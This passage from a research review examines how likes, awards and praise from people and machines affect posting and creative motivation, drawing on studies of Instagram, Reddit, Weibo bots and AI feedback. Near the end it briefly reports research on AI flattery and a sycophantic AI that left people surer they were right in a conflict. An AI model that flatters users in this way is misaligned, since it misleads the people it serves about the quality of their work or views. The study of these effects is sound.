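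When mainland China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia, the site lost most of its readers overnight, but contributors outside the mainland could still edit. Huang and Narayanan describe a study by Zhang and Zhu (2011) that used the block to show that people contribute more when they have more readers. No one had withdrawn praise from the remaining editors, so the prospect of being read seems to motivate people even without likes.

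The studies disagree about who responds most. On Behance, the half of artists with fewer past appreciations more than doubled their publishing in the first week, while the other half showed no clear change. An extra like presumably means more to someone who has received few. On Twitter, the most responsive users had older accounts and slightly more followers, and used the platform on fewer days. Many seem to have become less active over time. Having received little approval recently may affect how people respond more than being new to the platform does.

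### A reward-learning model of posting

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Lindström, Bellander and colleagues proposed a mechanism for these effects, using a theory that psychologists developed for rats pressing levers. A rat that gets more food per minute presses the lever sooner, because it misses out on more food when it pauses. The researchers treated posting as pressing the lever and likes as the food. In their model, people learn the average reward from posting and wait less between posts when that average rises.

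After each post, the model compares the likes received with what they cost:

surprise = L − C/t − A × t.

Here L is the number of likes on the latest post and t is the number of days since the one before. C is the person's sensitivity to effort, so C/t is the cost of posting again quickly. A is the average reward per day, after effort, that the person has come to expect. A × t is therefore what they would normally have earned in the time they waited. The person then updates the average:

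new A = old A + α × surprise.

The learning rate α determines how much a single result changes the person's expectations. For a given A, the total cost is lowest when the gap is t = √(C/A), which gets shorter as A rises.

Suppose the harbour poet has C = 20, expects A = 5 and gets 20 likes per poem. The best gap between poems is √(20/5) = 2 days. Subtracting 20/2 = 10 for effort and 5 × 2 = 10 for waiting from the 20 likes leaves a surprise of 0, so the poet keeps the same pace. If one poem then gets 40 likes, the surprise is 20, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the average A rises from 5 to 7. The best gap falls to √(20/7), or about 1.7 days. If every later poem also gets 40 likes, the average settles at 20 and the poet posts daily. If likes return to 20, the poet goes back to one poem every two days.

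The poet doesn't have to calculate any of this, because people in the full model adjust their typical gap between posts by trial and error. Individual gaps vary at random around that length. If a longer wait than last time was followed by a better result than expected, the typical gap lengthens, and if the result was worse than expected, it shortens. People in the model also post sooner whenever the average is high, whatever they have learned about timing.

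The model predicts that when the extra likes end, the poet will return to the earlier pace of writing, whereas crowding out would leave the poet writing less than before the likes arrived. Because the model has no term for enjoying the writing, it could not represent a loss of enjoyment if one occurred. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence that intrinsic motivation has survived.

Lindström and colleagues tested the model on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of the people used Instagram, and the others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where few people have money at stake. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than one in which each person posts at a steady average rate and ignores likes. Instagram users waited about 18 per cent less time between posts, a difference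 of about eight hours, when their average reward was high than when it was low. On the forums the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. One group of users hardly responded to likes.

These are records, not experiments, so they share the problem that Eckles and colleagues found on Facebook, where ordinary records exaggerated the effect of feedback roughly fivefold. On Instagram, a 1 per cent rise in the average reward went with a 0.34 per cent shorter gap between posts. The Facebook experiment implies that 1 per cent more feedback produces about 0.07 per cent more posts. The Instagram figure is about five times as large, which roughly matches the exaggeration on Facebook, although the two studies measure reward differently and on different platforms.

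To test whether likes can make people post faster, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes on a site resembling Instagram. Each meme received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varied. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers had drawn the numbers at random. Likes that no person had given were therefore enough to make people post faster, at least while they believed the likes came from people.

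The meme experiment supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about years of posting, because choosing a meme takes seconds and the participants had little else to do. The Behance results also fit the model imperfectly, since publishing seemed to return to normal while appreciations were still high. Lindström and colleagues found something similar on Instagram, where people with many followers appeared to get less value from each like. A model that values every like equally will overstate the effect of a constant supply of likes.

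### Adolescents and likes

In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024), da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues fitted the same model to the Instagram posts of 7,718 people aged about 13 to 19 and 8,895 aged about 30 to 39. The adolescents' learning rate was 44 per cent higher on average, so an unexpectedly high or low number of likes changed their posting more. But the effect size was only 0.08, so the two age groups overlapped almost entirely.

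The adolescents received about twice as many likes per post as the adults. They posted less often, waiting 2.2 days between posts on average compared with 1.3 for adults, so they weren't posting compulsively. Someone with a higher learning rate also loses interest sooner when they don't get likes.

In an experiment with 92 adolescents and 102 adults, a drop in likes affected mood more clearly than it affected posting. Participants posted memes that first received about 30 likes each and then 6 to 18. Adolescents' mood fell by 5.96 points on average and adults' by 2.71. The effect of the drop in likes on posting speed did not differ between the two age groups.

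da Silva Pinho and colleagues suggest that hiding like counts, which Instagram has allowed since 2021, could markedly change how young people use the app. Their own experiments don't test this. A hidden count would also be a different treatment from a low one, because it removes the comparison with other people as well as the reward.

### What people post

The reward-learning model concerns when people post, but if people also learn from likes which posts succeed, what they post should move towards whatever their audience rewards. Moral outrage is the best-known example. *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025) cites research by Brady and colleagues (2021) in which people who received positive feedback for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. Reward learning would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not establish that people became angrier, because they may have felt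 the same anger as before and learned that others wanted to hear about it.

A displayed score can influence what people choose even before anyone has responded to them. Wu and Zhao asked people to choose between comments in a simulated social media setting. Some saw only popularity scores, while others also saw an "expert" score, a language model's rating of how constructive each comment was. People who saw only popularity scores chose the more constructive comment 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for those who saw both. Participants chose between existing comments, so they may have been following a number without caring what it measured. If so, a platform that changes the score could change what people say without persuading them of anything.

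The best experiment on creative content used Reddit, a network of discussion forums where members could give each other an award called Gold. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), Burtch and his colleagues anonymously gave Gold to 905 users' posts, chosen at random, over two months. Recipients went on to write more frequent and longer posts, particularly if they were new to the community. Their later posts also stayed closer to what they had written before, which the researchers call exploitation (making more of what has already worked). An earlier version of the research, *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (Burtch, He and colleagues, 2019), described recognition as a "double-edged sword" because it increased the amount of content but made it less novel.

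Because the awards were random, the winning posts were on average no better than the posts that won nothing. Yet recipients appear to have taken Gold as a sign that they should write more of the same. Newcomers have the most reason to read it that way, since they know little about what the community likes. The harbour poet, given an award for a sad poem about boats, might write five more like it. This would be sensible, since the poet would have no way of knowing that the award was unrelated to the poem's quality.

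Recognition can instead increase novelty. On a digital art-sharing network, artists randomly chosen to receive recognition then made images that were less like both the recognised work and their own past work. Perhaps visual artists expect credit for originality, while Reddit users expect it for fitting in. Artists skilled enough to attract recognition may also feel free to take risks once they have it. Neither explanation is secure, because the two experiments differ in many ways, including how the researchers measured novelty in text and in pictures. Together, the experiments are evidence against any general claim that approval makes people repeat themselves.

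Lindström and colleagues cite an analysis by Cheng and colleagues (2014) in which users wrote worse posts after receiving negative evaluations, although learning theory predicts that they would improve. A downvote shows that people disliked a post but not how to improve it, and it may also make the writer resentful.

### What a change in posting can mean

Even a perfect experiment on likes would leave the motive uncertain, because different motives could produce identical posts. Suppose the harbour poet gets more likes for free verse and gives up rhyme. The poet may have learned that these readers prefer free verse, but still prefer rhyme as much as ever. They may want the status that likes bring and be willing to write whatever earns it. Or they may have come to think that free verse is better, or that a poem is good if people like it. That last change would come close to what philosophers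 call value capture.

Toubia and Stephen (2013) tried to separate two motives for posting by giving followers to randomly chosen Twitter users. A larger audience gives people who enjoy reaching readers more reason to post, but it gives people who post to gain followers less reason, because each further follower adds less to their image. According to Mummalaneni and colleagues, Toubia and Stephen found that both motives affected posting but concluded that image mattered more. The followers were fake, but this would not affect a user's wish to look popular as long as the user didn't notice.

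The result depends on the assumption that each motive predicts a different response to a larger audience. A growing audience could also make people post less because they become nervous or feel obliged to write something better. And enjoying reaching readers is not quite what psychologists mean by intrinsic motivation, which includes the pleasure of writing a poem that no one else will read. Someone who gets a lot of that pleasure might post the same amount however many followers they had, so researchers could not detect it from changes in their posting.

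Interviews can show what likes mean to people, which counts of posts do not. *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions* concluded that adolescents treat the number of likes as a sign of whether their peers have accepted or rejected the self they presented. This lets them try out different selves, and the older ones seemed more aware of doing so. Likes could therefore help one teenager discover an interest and lead another to hide one. But people do not always know why they changed, and someone who now writes for likes may sincerely say that their taste has matured.

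Better evidence would come from what people do when no likes are available. If the poet still writes free verse in a private notebook, or for readers known to prefer rhyme, seeking likes is a poor explanation for the choice. Researchers could also ask the poet to rank old poems before and after a period of feedback, with the like counts hidden. The Behance study came closest to measuring private behaviour by recording time spent in the design software, but time is a measure of effort, so it can't show what people were trying to achieve.

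## Experiments comparing feedback from machines and from people

Random likes made people post memes faster in Lindström and colleagues' experiment, but those people thought the likes came from other participants. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) studied praise that openly came from a machine. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received praise that seemed sincere, another received flattery they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received generic feedback.

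Compared with the generic-feedback group, the flattered group reported better moods, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person, but their evidence about flattery from people came from earlier research.

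### Computers as social actors

Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves explained results like these with the theory that computers are social actors. For most of human evolution, social cues such as praise came only from living creatures, mostly other people. On this theory, people developed quick, automatic responses to those cues, and similar cues from a computer trigger the same responses, whether or not people believe it has feelings. The harbour poet could know that nobody had read the poem and still be pleased by a compliment on it.

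Reeves and Nass thought these responses were universal and that experience with computers would not weaken them. Heyselaar (2023) tested this in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* by repeating a 1994 experiment on politeness. A desktop computer taught people facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. People then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. In 1994, those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.5, but each group had only about ten people. Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, both groups averaged 5.7.

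Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. But the experiment tested politeness, not flattery, and the desktop program avoided the word "I" and any hint of emotion, unlike most chatbots. Participants may also have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data. The result doesn't refute Fogg and Nass, but it is a good reason not to assume that people will respond to machine praise in 2026 as they did in 1997.

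Mishra (2024), in *AI's Honey Trap*, describes an experiment he published in 2006 in which computers praised or criticised people after easy and hard tasks. People took the feedback at face value and preferred praise even when the task was trivial. They responded socially to the computer, but did not look for hidden meanings in its praise as they might have with a teacher, whose warm praise for an easy success can imply a low opinion of the learner.

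Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, tested whether computer praise also affects motivation. A quiz program gave some of their 134 students praise after correct answers ("Wow! You are doing a fine job!") and gave others criticism after wrong ones ("No, what is wrong with you"). Overall, the two groups did not differ reliably in intrinsic motivation, how able they felt or how much they remembered. Students who read the criticism on screen reported slightly more intrinsic motivation than those who read the praise, but students who also heard the criticism aloud reported the least of any group.

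Bracken and colleagues suggest that constant praise in educational software may defeat its own purpose because users infer that the computer thinks they are stupid. Their data provide little support for this. Every student got either praise or criticism, so the experiment could not test whether praise was better than no feedback. The questionnaire also measured intrinsic motivation partly by asking how students felt when the computer told them they were right, which doesn't measure whether they enjoyed the quiz.

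In five more recent studies of shops with human or robot staff, Chai, Li and Huang (2026), in *Machine talk*, found that consumers were more receptive to flattery from robots but preferred praise from people. Consumers thought that people who flattered them were self-interested and that people who praised them meant well, but that robots had no motive in either case. Making the robot look more human did not change this, but drawing attention to its thought processes did, and consumers then favoured praise over flattery more strongly. A chatbot that displays its reasoning might therefore lose some of a machine's advantage in flattery, though a shop robot is rather different from a chatbot.

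### The same words from a different source

Machine feedback can affect people differently from human feedback because the words are different or because people know where the words came from. Researchers can study the words alone by hiding the source. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) describes an experiment by Er and colleagues (2025) that gave students on a Java course feedback from either an instructor or GPT-4, now a rather old model. The students did not know which they had, but those with the instructor's feedback found it more useful and improved their assignments more. However, Kaliisa and colleagues' meta-analysis of 41 studies found no reliable overall difference in learning between the two kinds of feedback, though results varied a great deal from study to study.

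To study the effect of the label, researchers keep the words the same and change the stated source. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this to study feeling heard, and Rubin and colleagues (2025) did it to study empathy. According to Vu and colleagues, this research shows that people rate identical messages as less empathic and supportive when they think an AI wrote them. Even an unprompted suspicion that AI was involved makes a message seem less supportive. Nazaretsky and colleagues later had students rate real feedback before and after learning its source. Students rated the AI feedback lower once they knew, especially on how genuine it was.

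Believing that feedback comes from an AI can raise or lower people's opinion of the provider. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus found that people trusted the provider more, particularly its expertise, when they thought it was an AI. Abendschein and colleagues found that people rated a grader lower on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill when they thought it was an AI. People's opinions of the provider did not consistently match their opinions of the feedback itself. In Morris and Maes's coding experiment, learners rated the feedback about equally helpful whether they thought it came from a teaching assistant or an AI.

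The label seems to matter more when people want to know whether somebody understands or cares than when they want to know whether advice is useful. If so, the harbour poet should care more about the source of "This is a beautiful poem" than about the source of "The third line repeats the image in the first". No one appears to have compared these two kinds of comment while varying the label, but two studies of students offer some support for the idea.

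*Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008) gave college students detailed comments on an essay, supposedly from either their instructor or a computer. Some of the 464 students also received praise, a grade or both. The detailed comments helped students improve their essays whether they thought the comments came from the instructor or the computer, and mattered more than praise or grades. In a follow-up, some students who thought a computer had assessed them discounted its praise because they assumed it gave everyone the same compliments. They could check a specific correction against the essay, so they had no such reason to discount it.

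Vu and colleagues kept both the tutor and the style of feedback the same. Each of 27 computing students had two text-chat sessions, one with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor, and the same researcher played both. The tutor praised correct answers with lines such as "Nice work, you did that without help!" The students felt equally competent in both sessions. They felt more connected to the supposed human, with a median score of 19 out of 24 compared with 16, and enjoyed that session slightly more. None of the differences met the stricter threshold for statistical significance the researchers set because they tested four outcomes.

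In interviews, eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, and some found its praise artificial, although a person had typed every word. Some students worked harder for a human tutor, but others felt pressure to avoid mistakes or ask fewer questions. A poet who fears looking foolish might likewise show a bot an early draft that they wouldn't show a friend.

### Writing for a machine judge

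Whether people expect a machine or a person to judge their work can affect it before any feedback arrives. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, people who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones than people who expected a graduate student, but the captions were worse for their length. Both groups received eight dollars, plus a dollar for each caption in the top 30 per cent for its picture.

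Ranking the captions also ruled out leniency as an explanation. If the researchers had paid a dollar for every caption that scored at least 7 out of 10, anyone who thought ChatGPT was a generous marker could have put in less effort and still expected the money. Under a ranking, a generous marker raises everyone's score without improving anyone's chance of a bonus. But writers may still have had different ideas about what each judge would notice. If they thought ChatGPT could not tell a polished caption from a merely long one, adding words was a sensible way to compete.

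How much better the captions for human judges were depends on who marked them. ChatGPT marked every caption, and gave those written for a human an average of 6.32 out of 9, compared with 6.05 for those written for ChatGPT itself. The human markers slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, by 0.10 points, but they also gave about one extra point for every 100 characters. Captions for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer on average, which was worth about 0.22 points. Taking that away leaves

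0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12,

a small advantage for captions written for a human.

Almog and colleagues assigned the judge at random, but adjusting for caption length can reintroduce the differences between writers that random assignment removed, because the judge affected how much people wrote. Someone who writes 250 characters for a graduate student may be a more diligent writer than someone who writes 250 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's marks need no such adjustment and are better evidence that quality fell.

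People writing for ChatGPT also pasted text into 20.1 per cent of their captions, about twice the share for people writing for a human, and some of that text probably came from AI tools. The human markers liked pasted captions. When the researchers analysed pasted and typed captions separately, the human markers' scores no longer differed reliably between captions written for ChatGPT and those written for a human, but ChatGPT still gave higher marks to those written for a human. People may have felt less embarrassed about using AI when they were writing for ChatGPT.

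An AI's judgement may also provoke weaker feelings than a person's. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 Minecraft players made iron pickaxes in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a human or AI manager rated the players and set their pay. An AI that followed rules written by people paid an average of 18 cents a round and human managers paid 29 cents, yet the players' reported motivation did not detectably fall under the AI. It did fall under a second AI, which paid 11 cents.

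Good ratings also had somewhat less effect when they came from a machine. Players felt more fairly treated when their rating beat their own estimate of their skill than when it fell short, but this difference was about half as large under the rule-based AI as under human managers. Caption writers were a little less happy about a high score from ChatGPT than about one from a person. If machine praise works the same way, it may encourage people less than human praise does, and machine criticism may also hurt them less. However, both experiments attached money to the judgement, which could change how people react to it.

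### When learners doubt the human label

The comments in Morris and Maes's coding experiment varied with each learner's code but mixed encouragement and correction in the same way. Learners who believed a teaching assistant had written the comments spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 seconds for those who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI.

Twenty-three of the 50 learners in the teaching-assistant group (46 per cent) did not believe their feedback came from a teaching assistant. They wrote shorter and less complex programs than learners who knew their feedback came from an AI. About a quarter of them said they skimmed the feedback, compared with at most a tenth of the other groups. They also reported the least interest in the task, 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.52 among those who believed the label and 4.22 and 4.37 in the two AI groups.

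Being watched does not seem to explain the pattern, since believers, doubters and learners in the AI groups all felt equally observed and judged. But believers were much more likely than doubters to say they would have worked as hard if nobody had reviewed their code. Morris and Maes think that credible attention from a person supported intrinsic motivation, and that a false claim of human attention damaged it. They measured motivation with single survey questions, so this explanation is tentative.

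The researchers assigned the label at random, but participants decided for themselves whether to believe it. Before the experiment, believers and doubters had similar experience with coding and AI, and similar opinions of AI and human assistants. But the researchers asked about belief only at the end, so it is unclear whether doubt came before low engagement or after it. A bored learner may have skimmed the comments and then decided that no person had written them. Someone who submitted very little code may have received blander comments that seemed more machine-written.

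Putting the believers and doubters back together restores the random comparison. Compared with learners who waited for AI feedback, believers spent longer on the task (d = 0.61) and doubters spent less time (d = −0.70). Weighting the two effects by the number of people gives roughly

(27 × 0.61 − 23 × 0.70) / 50 ≈ 0.01.

So the human label had almost no effect on time overall. The same calculation for code complexity gives about −0.24, in favour of the AI label. These figures are approximate, because each effect size uses a slightly different spread, but they show that the human label helps only when participants who doubted it are excluded. A platform that passed bots off as people couldn't exclude the users who doubted it. Morris and Maes reasonably suggest that an honest AI label is safer where people are unlikely to believe a human one. Their sample may have been unusually suspicious,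 since many people who take part in online studies know AI well. Students would have less reason to doubt an assistant they had met.

### Whether praise needs someone who could withhold it

One might argue that machine praise is empty because praise needs a praiser who could have withheld it. "Could have withheld it" could mean that the praiser would have said something else about worse work, or that the praiser freely chose whether to approve at all. A machine can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

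Suppose that half of the harbour poet's poems are good, and that a friend praises 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. When the friend praises a poem, the chance that it is good is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If a bot praises every poem, the chance that a praised poem is good stays at 0.5, so the praise contains no information about quality. But a bot that praised good and bad poems at the same rates as the friend would be just as informative, whether or not it chose anything. The students who discounted the computer's praise in Lipnevich and Smith's follow-up were objecting to praise that everybody gets, and a more selective program would have met their objection.

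Selective praise from an AI would not satisfy someone who wants a person's regard. Students whose tutor responded to their particular answers still doubted that an AI could care about them, and the consumers in Chai and colleagues' study valued human praise because they thought it was well meant. The Reddit awards were random, so they didn't reflect quality either, but recipients could suppose that another member had chosen their post.

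Fogg and Nass's flattery met neither condition, but it still improved people's mood even though they knew that the praise did not depend on their work. The argument is therefore wrong as a prediction about feelings, but it still holds as a claim about what praise is worth, because people can enjoy a compliment that gives them no reason to think better of their work. Pleasant responses can also mislead people. In Cheng (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right.

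### Praise and help

Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people had lower intrinsic motivation after working with generative AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) links AI help with giving up sooner and doing worse without it. Both concern help with the work rather than feedback on it, so they don't show that AI feedback harms motivation. An AI that praises the finished harbour poem leaves all of the writing to the poet, whereas one that drafts the poem takes over some of the writing and may make writing the next poem alone seem slow and dull.

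Effort is one reason to distinguish AI praise from AI help with the work itself. People often value things more when they have worked hard on them, and the second study of *Made in the Image of the Creator?* tested whether this alone could explain why creators value AI-assisted work less. Praise for a finished poem cannot reduce the effort that went into it, although it might reduce the effort the poet puts into revising it.

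Help from a machine does not always discourage people. In Fogg and Nass (1997), *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and worked longer and better. Vu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT-based teaching improved students' feelings and motivation compared with no such support. Chatbots often compliment a draft and rewrite it in the same reply, so studies of ordinary use will mix the effects of praise and help. To separate them, researchers would need to give some people praise alone, some help alone, some both and some neither.

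### After the feedback stops

None of these experiments on praise, labels or assessment used the free-choice measure. Morris and Maes came closest by recording time on a self-paced tutorial, but the feedback continued throughout, and they did not measure whether learners kept drawing with code after the comments ended. The experiments therefore cannot show whether machine praise crowds out intrinsic motivation in the way the puzzle and drawing experiments tested.

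Most of these experiments were also short. Bracken's quiz took 30 to 40 minutes, the Minecraft experiment about 40 minutes, the coding tutorial about an hour, and the captions experiment 75 minutes on average. The tutoring study took a median of 86 minutes, including its questionnaires and interview. Lipnevich and Smith's students revised a single essay.

*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) is the only study here that clearly lasted longer than the others, but it examined exercise partners, not praise. The researchers counted people's steps before, during and after a period with a human or AI partner. Both kinds of partner helped people keep exercising. Human partners gave people bursts of motivation but also discouraged them at times. People did not see the AI as a rival worth comparing themselves to, because it made no "real effort".

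Longer studies of other social machines suggest that their initial benefits fade. Heyselaar describes one in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks, and liked it less and felt less close to it with each conversation. In another, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. If the same happens with machine praise, single-session experiments exaggerate how much people enjoy it. They may also miss any harm that begins only once people expect a compliment every time.

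## Comments and awards from bots on live platforms

On live platforms, bots respond to things people chose to post, often where friends and strangers can see. A bot's comment can affect the author directly, by pleasing or annoying them, and indirectly, by drawing other people into the conversation. Researchers have looked for both effects on Weibo and Reddit. On SocialAI, where every account except the user's is a bot, only the direct effect is possible.

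### How other people respond to a bot's comment

Weibo's bot, CommentRobot, uses a language model to write comments, which it posts from its own account. It comments on some posts unprompted, and users can request a comment by tagging it. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) studied more than 106,000 posts written by 64,000 people in January 2024, soon after the bot's launch. Their main analysis used the first post in which each person tagged the bot. The bot answered only about 40 per cent of these requests, so they could compare people who got a comment with people who asked for one and did not.

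Posts with a bot comment drew 23 per cent more comments and 11 per cent more likes, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), an announcement from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Many of the people who joined in were talking to each other, not to the bot.

The bot answered plain requests for a comment much more often than questions or posts about someone's feelings, and friends may respond differently to these posts whatever the bot does. Gao and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the author's characteristics and the time of day. When they also compared posts by the same person, those with a bot comment got about a third more comments than those without. The bot usually replied within a minute, so it was probably not picking posts that were already popular.

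The researchers also used an instrumental variable, which changes the chance of a bot comment but affects how people respond only through that comment. One of their instruments was the number of other people who tagged the bot within a minute of the post. The bot is less likely to answer a request when it gets many at once, and the person posting can't control how many others tag it. If posts from busy minutes also get fewer comments from people, the missing bot comments could be the reason.

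The size of the effect comes from a division. In this study, 100 extra requests cut the chance of a bot comment by about 4 percentage points. Suppose that posts competing with 100 extra requests also get 1 per cent fewer comments from people. A bot comment would then be worth roughly

1 / 0.04 = 25 per cent more comments.

The division also magnifies errors. If friends have more to read in busy minutes, and each post loses another 1 per cent of its comments as a result, the estimate doubles to 50 per cent. An error like this may have occurred, because the actual estimates imply that one bot comment multiplies comments from people by about seventeen and likes by about fifty. Gao and colleagues argue that posts written within so short a window hardly compete for attention on so large a platform, and the effect remained when they left out quiet hours. Still, it is hard to believe that one bot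 comment could have so large an effect.

Their other instrument was whether the author had interacted with the bot before. Authors who had done so averaged 4.4 comments on their earlier posts, compared with 2.7 for other authors, but fewer likes. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but the averages varied too much to show that the two groups were alike. The instruments therefore add little to the case for a 23 per cent increase, which depends mainly on the ordinary comparison.

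An online experiment with 348 active Weibo users avoided the problem of how the bot chose posts by randomly assigning participants to see posts with no comment, a comment from a person or a comment from the bot. Participants then said how likely they were to like the post or comment on it. Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025) reports that comments from people and from the bot increased this likelihood about equally, compared with no comment. Participants who said they would respond to a post with a bot comment often explained that the comment was relevant or comforting. They were only predicting their own behaviour, but the result makes it more likely that the increase on Weibo was real.

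Supportive comments don't always attract more responses. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, randomly varied the comments beneath a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached around a million people in the United States. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and link clicks by 15 to 43 per cent compared with no comments, but supportive ones had little effect. Most people in the Weibo study were asking for a reply, so a friendly comment may have signalled to their friends that conversation was welcome. A supportive comment under a campaign's post gives readers less reason to join in.

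### Whether recipients post more

Weibo hoped the bot would make people more active. *Is Social Bot Socializing?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2024), an earlier version of the research, found no significant effect on later posting by people who received its comments. The published version, *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, reports that recipients wrote more posts related to the bot but did not post more overall. The shift in what they posted may have been trivial, since many posts that tag the bot only ask it for a comment.

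The lack of an increase is weak evidence on whether bot comments motivate people less than human ones, because even human feedback would have had a tiny effect at this scale. If an author writes ten posts a month that normally get equal numbers of comments, and one of them gets 23 per cent more, the author's total rises by 2.3 per cent. In the Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues, 10 per cent more feedback produced 0.7 per cent more posts. At that rate the author would write about 0.16 per cent more, or roughly one extra post for every 600. An effect that small could easily have gone undetected in the Weibo study.

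Gao recommends directing the bot to active users, whose posts gained more from its comments, and told Gies Business that these users "will become even more active". But the researchers measured those gains in likes and comments from other people. A platform might welcome more likes and comments, but they are not evidence that the bot motivates anyone to write.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) gave awards at random on Reddit, so it did not need an instrumental variable. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments from 12 forums about practical advice and general knowledge. These were written by fairly inexperienced users, with fewer than 500 comments and 100 posts each. Most received a one-dollar award, which appears as a badge below the post or comment, while a control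 group received nothing. Few recipients could have turned the award into money.

Each award came with a private message from one of two accounts, both run by software. One introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop", while the other looked like a person's and began "Hi, Reddit stranger". The message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's clear reasoning, their empathy, their moral integrity, or a win in "today's lottery". Every message ended with "Keep it up!" The two accounts and four reasons made eight kinds of award. With the control group, there were nine groups, each with between 263 and 275 posts or comments. The researchers assigned the reasons at random, so the praise was not based on what anyone had written.

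None of the awards detectably increased how often recipients posted or how much they wrote in the next 12 hours. People who won the bot's lottery posted less often than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Their language was also less positive (p = 0.037), though this comparison covers only the minority of people who wrote enough both before and after the award. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the award had no effect.

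These p-values make the evidence of harm look stronger than it is. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for making many comparisons, but reported uncorrected values once they saw the surprising results. Suppose that no award had any effect and that the eight comparisons with the control group were independent. The chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34.

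The planned correction would require the smallest of eight p-values to be below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. The fall in words written would not meet that threshold, even before counting the other outcomes tested. The study also found no significant difference in activity between people who won the bot's lottery and people who won the apparent human's, so there is little reason to blame the fall on the bot's identity.

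Recipients did notice who had given them the award. More of them wrote back to the apparent human than to the bot, usually with thanks. They also replied to the apparent human less often when the award came from a lottery than when it came with praise for their reasoning or integrity. Among people who wrote back, those the apparent human had praised for integrity later posted more than the control group (p = 0.042, also uncorrected). But people who write back are already active on Reddit at that moment, so the groups are no longer random.

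The earlier experiment by Burtch and colleagues found that Reddit awards did lead people to post more. Those awards were anonymous, and the experiment had about three times as many people in each group. Reddit withdrew its old award system in 2023 and later introduced a more commercial one, which may have made awards less meaningful. Oda and colleagues also suggest that bots and aggressive monetisation have made users more cynical about small gestures, though their experiment did not test this. Awards from the apparent human did not increase activity either, so reactions to an openly labelled bot can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments.

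The researchers considered adding a public comment written by GPT-4 to each award. They dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive, and they feared that Reddit users would object.

Ahmad (2024), in *Examining content production on online platforms*, planned a field experiment that would address creation more directly. An automated script would post comments written by a language model, choosing the category of comment at random, and the researchers would measure engagement and later content production. The random choice could show whether different kinds of machine comment differ in their effects on what people go on to produce.

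### Replies in an influencer's name

In 2024 Weibo began offering influencers an AI agent that answers comments from the influencer's own account. The replies carry an "AI Agent" tag, and influencers do not write or approve them. Under a post about carrot juice, for example, a follower wrote that they liked the tomato flavour. The agent replied that tomato was great too and suggested trying something different next time. *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, by Gao and three colleagues at the University of Virginia, examined what followers did after getting these replies.

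The researchers identified 225 influencers who had switched on the agent in the summer of 2024. It answered only about 5 per cent of comments (Levitt, 2026, *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*). The researchers compared how commenting changed over time among followers who got a reply and followers who commented on the same posts but got none. This comparison cancels out differences that existed before the reply, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

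After getting an AI reply, followers commented on about 0.1 more of the influencer's posts a day. The average for all followers in the study was 0.29 posts a day. The increase faded after about two weeks. The agent did not seem to favour frequent commenters or any other type of follower the researchers could measure, but Weibo does not publish how it chooses whom to reply to, so followers who got replies may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

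Novelty probably accounts for some of the increase. When the researchers repeated the analysis on posts from November and December 2024, when people already knew about the agents, the effect was still positive but only 0.01 to 0.03 extra posts a day. The figures from the first weeks are therefore a poor guide to the long-run effect, although the percentage change may not have fallen as much, since followers in the later sample may have commented less in general.

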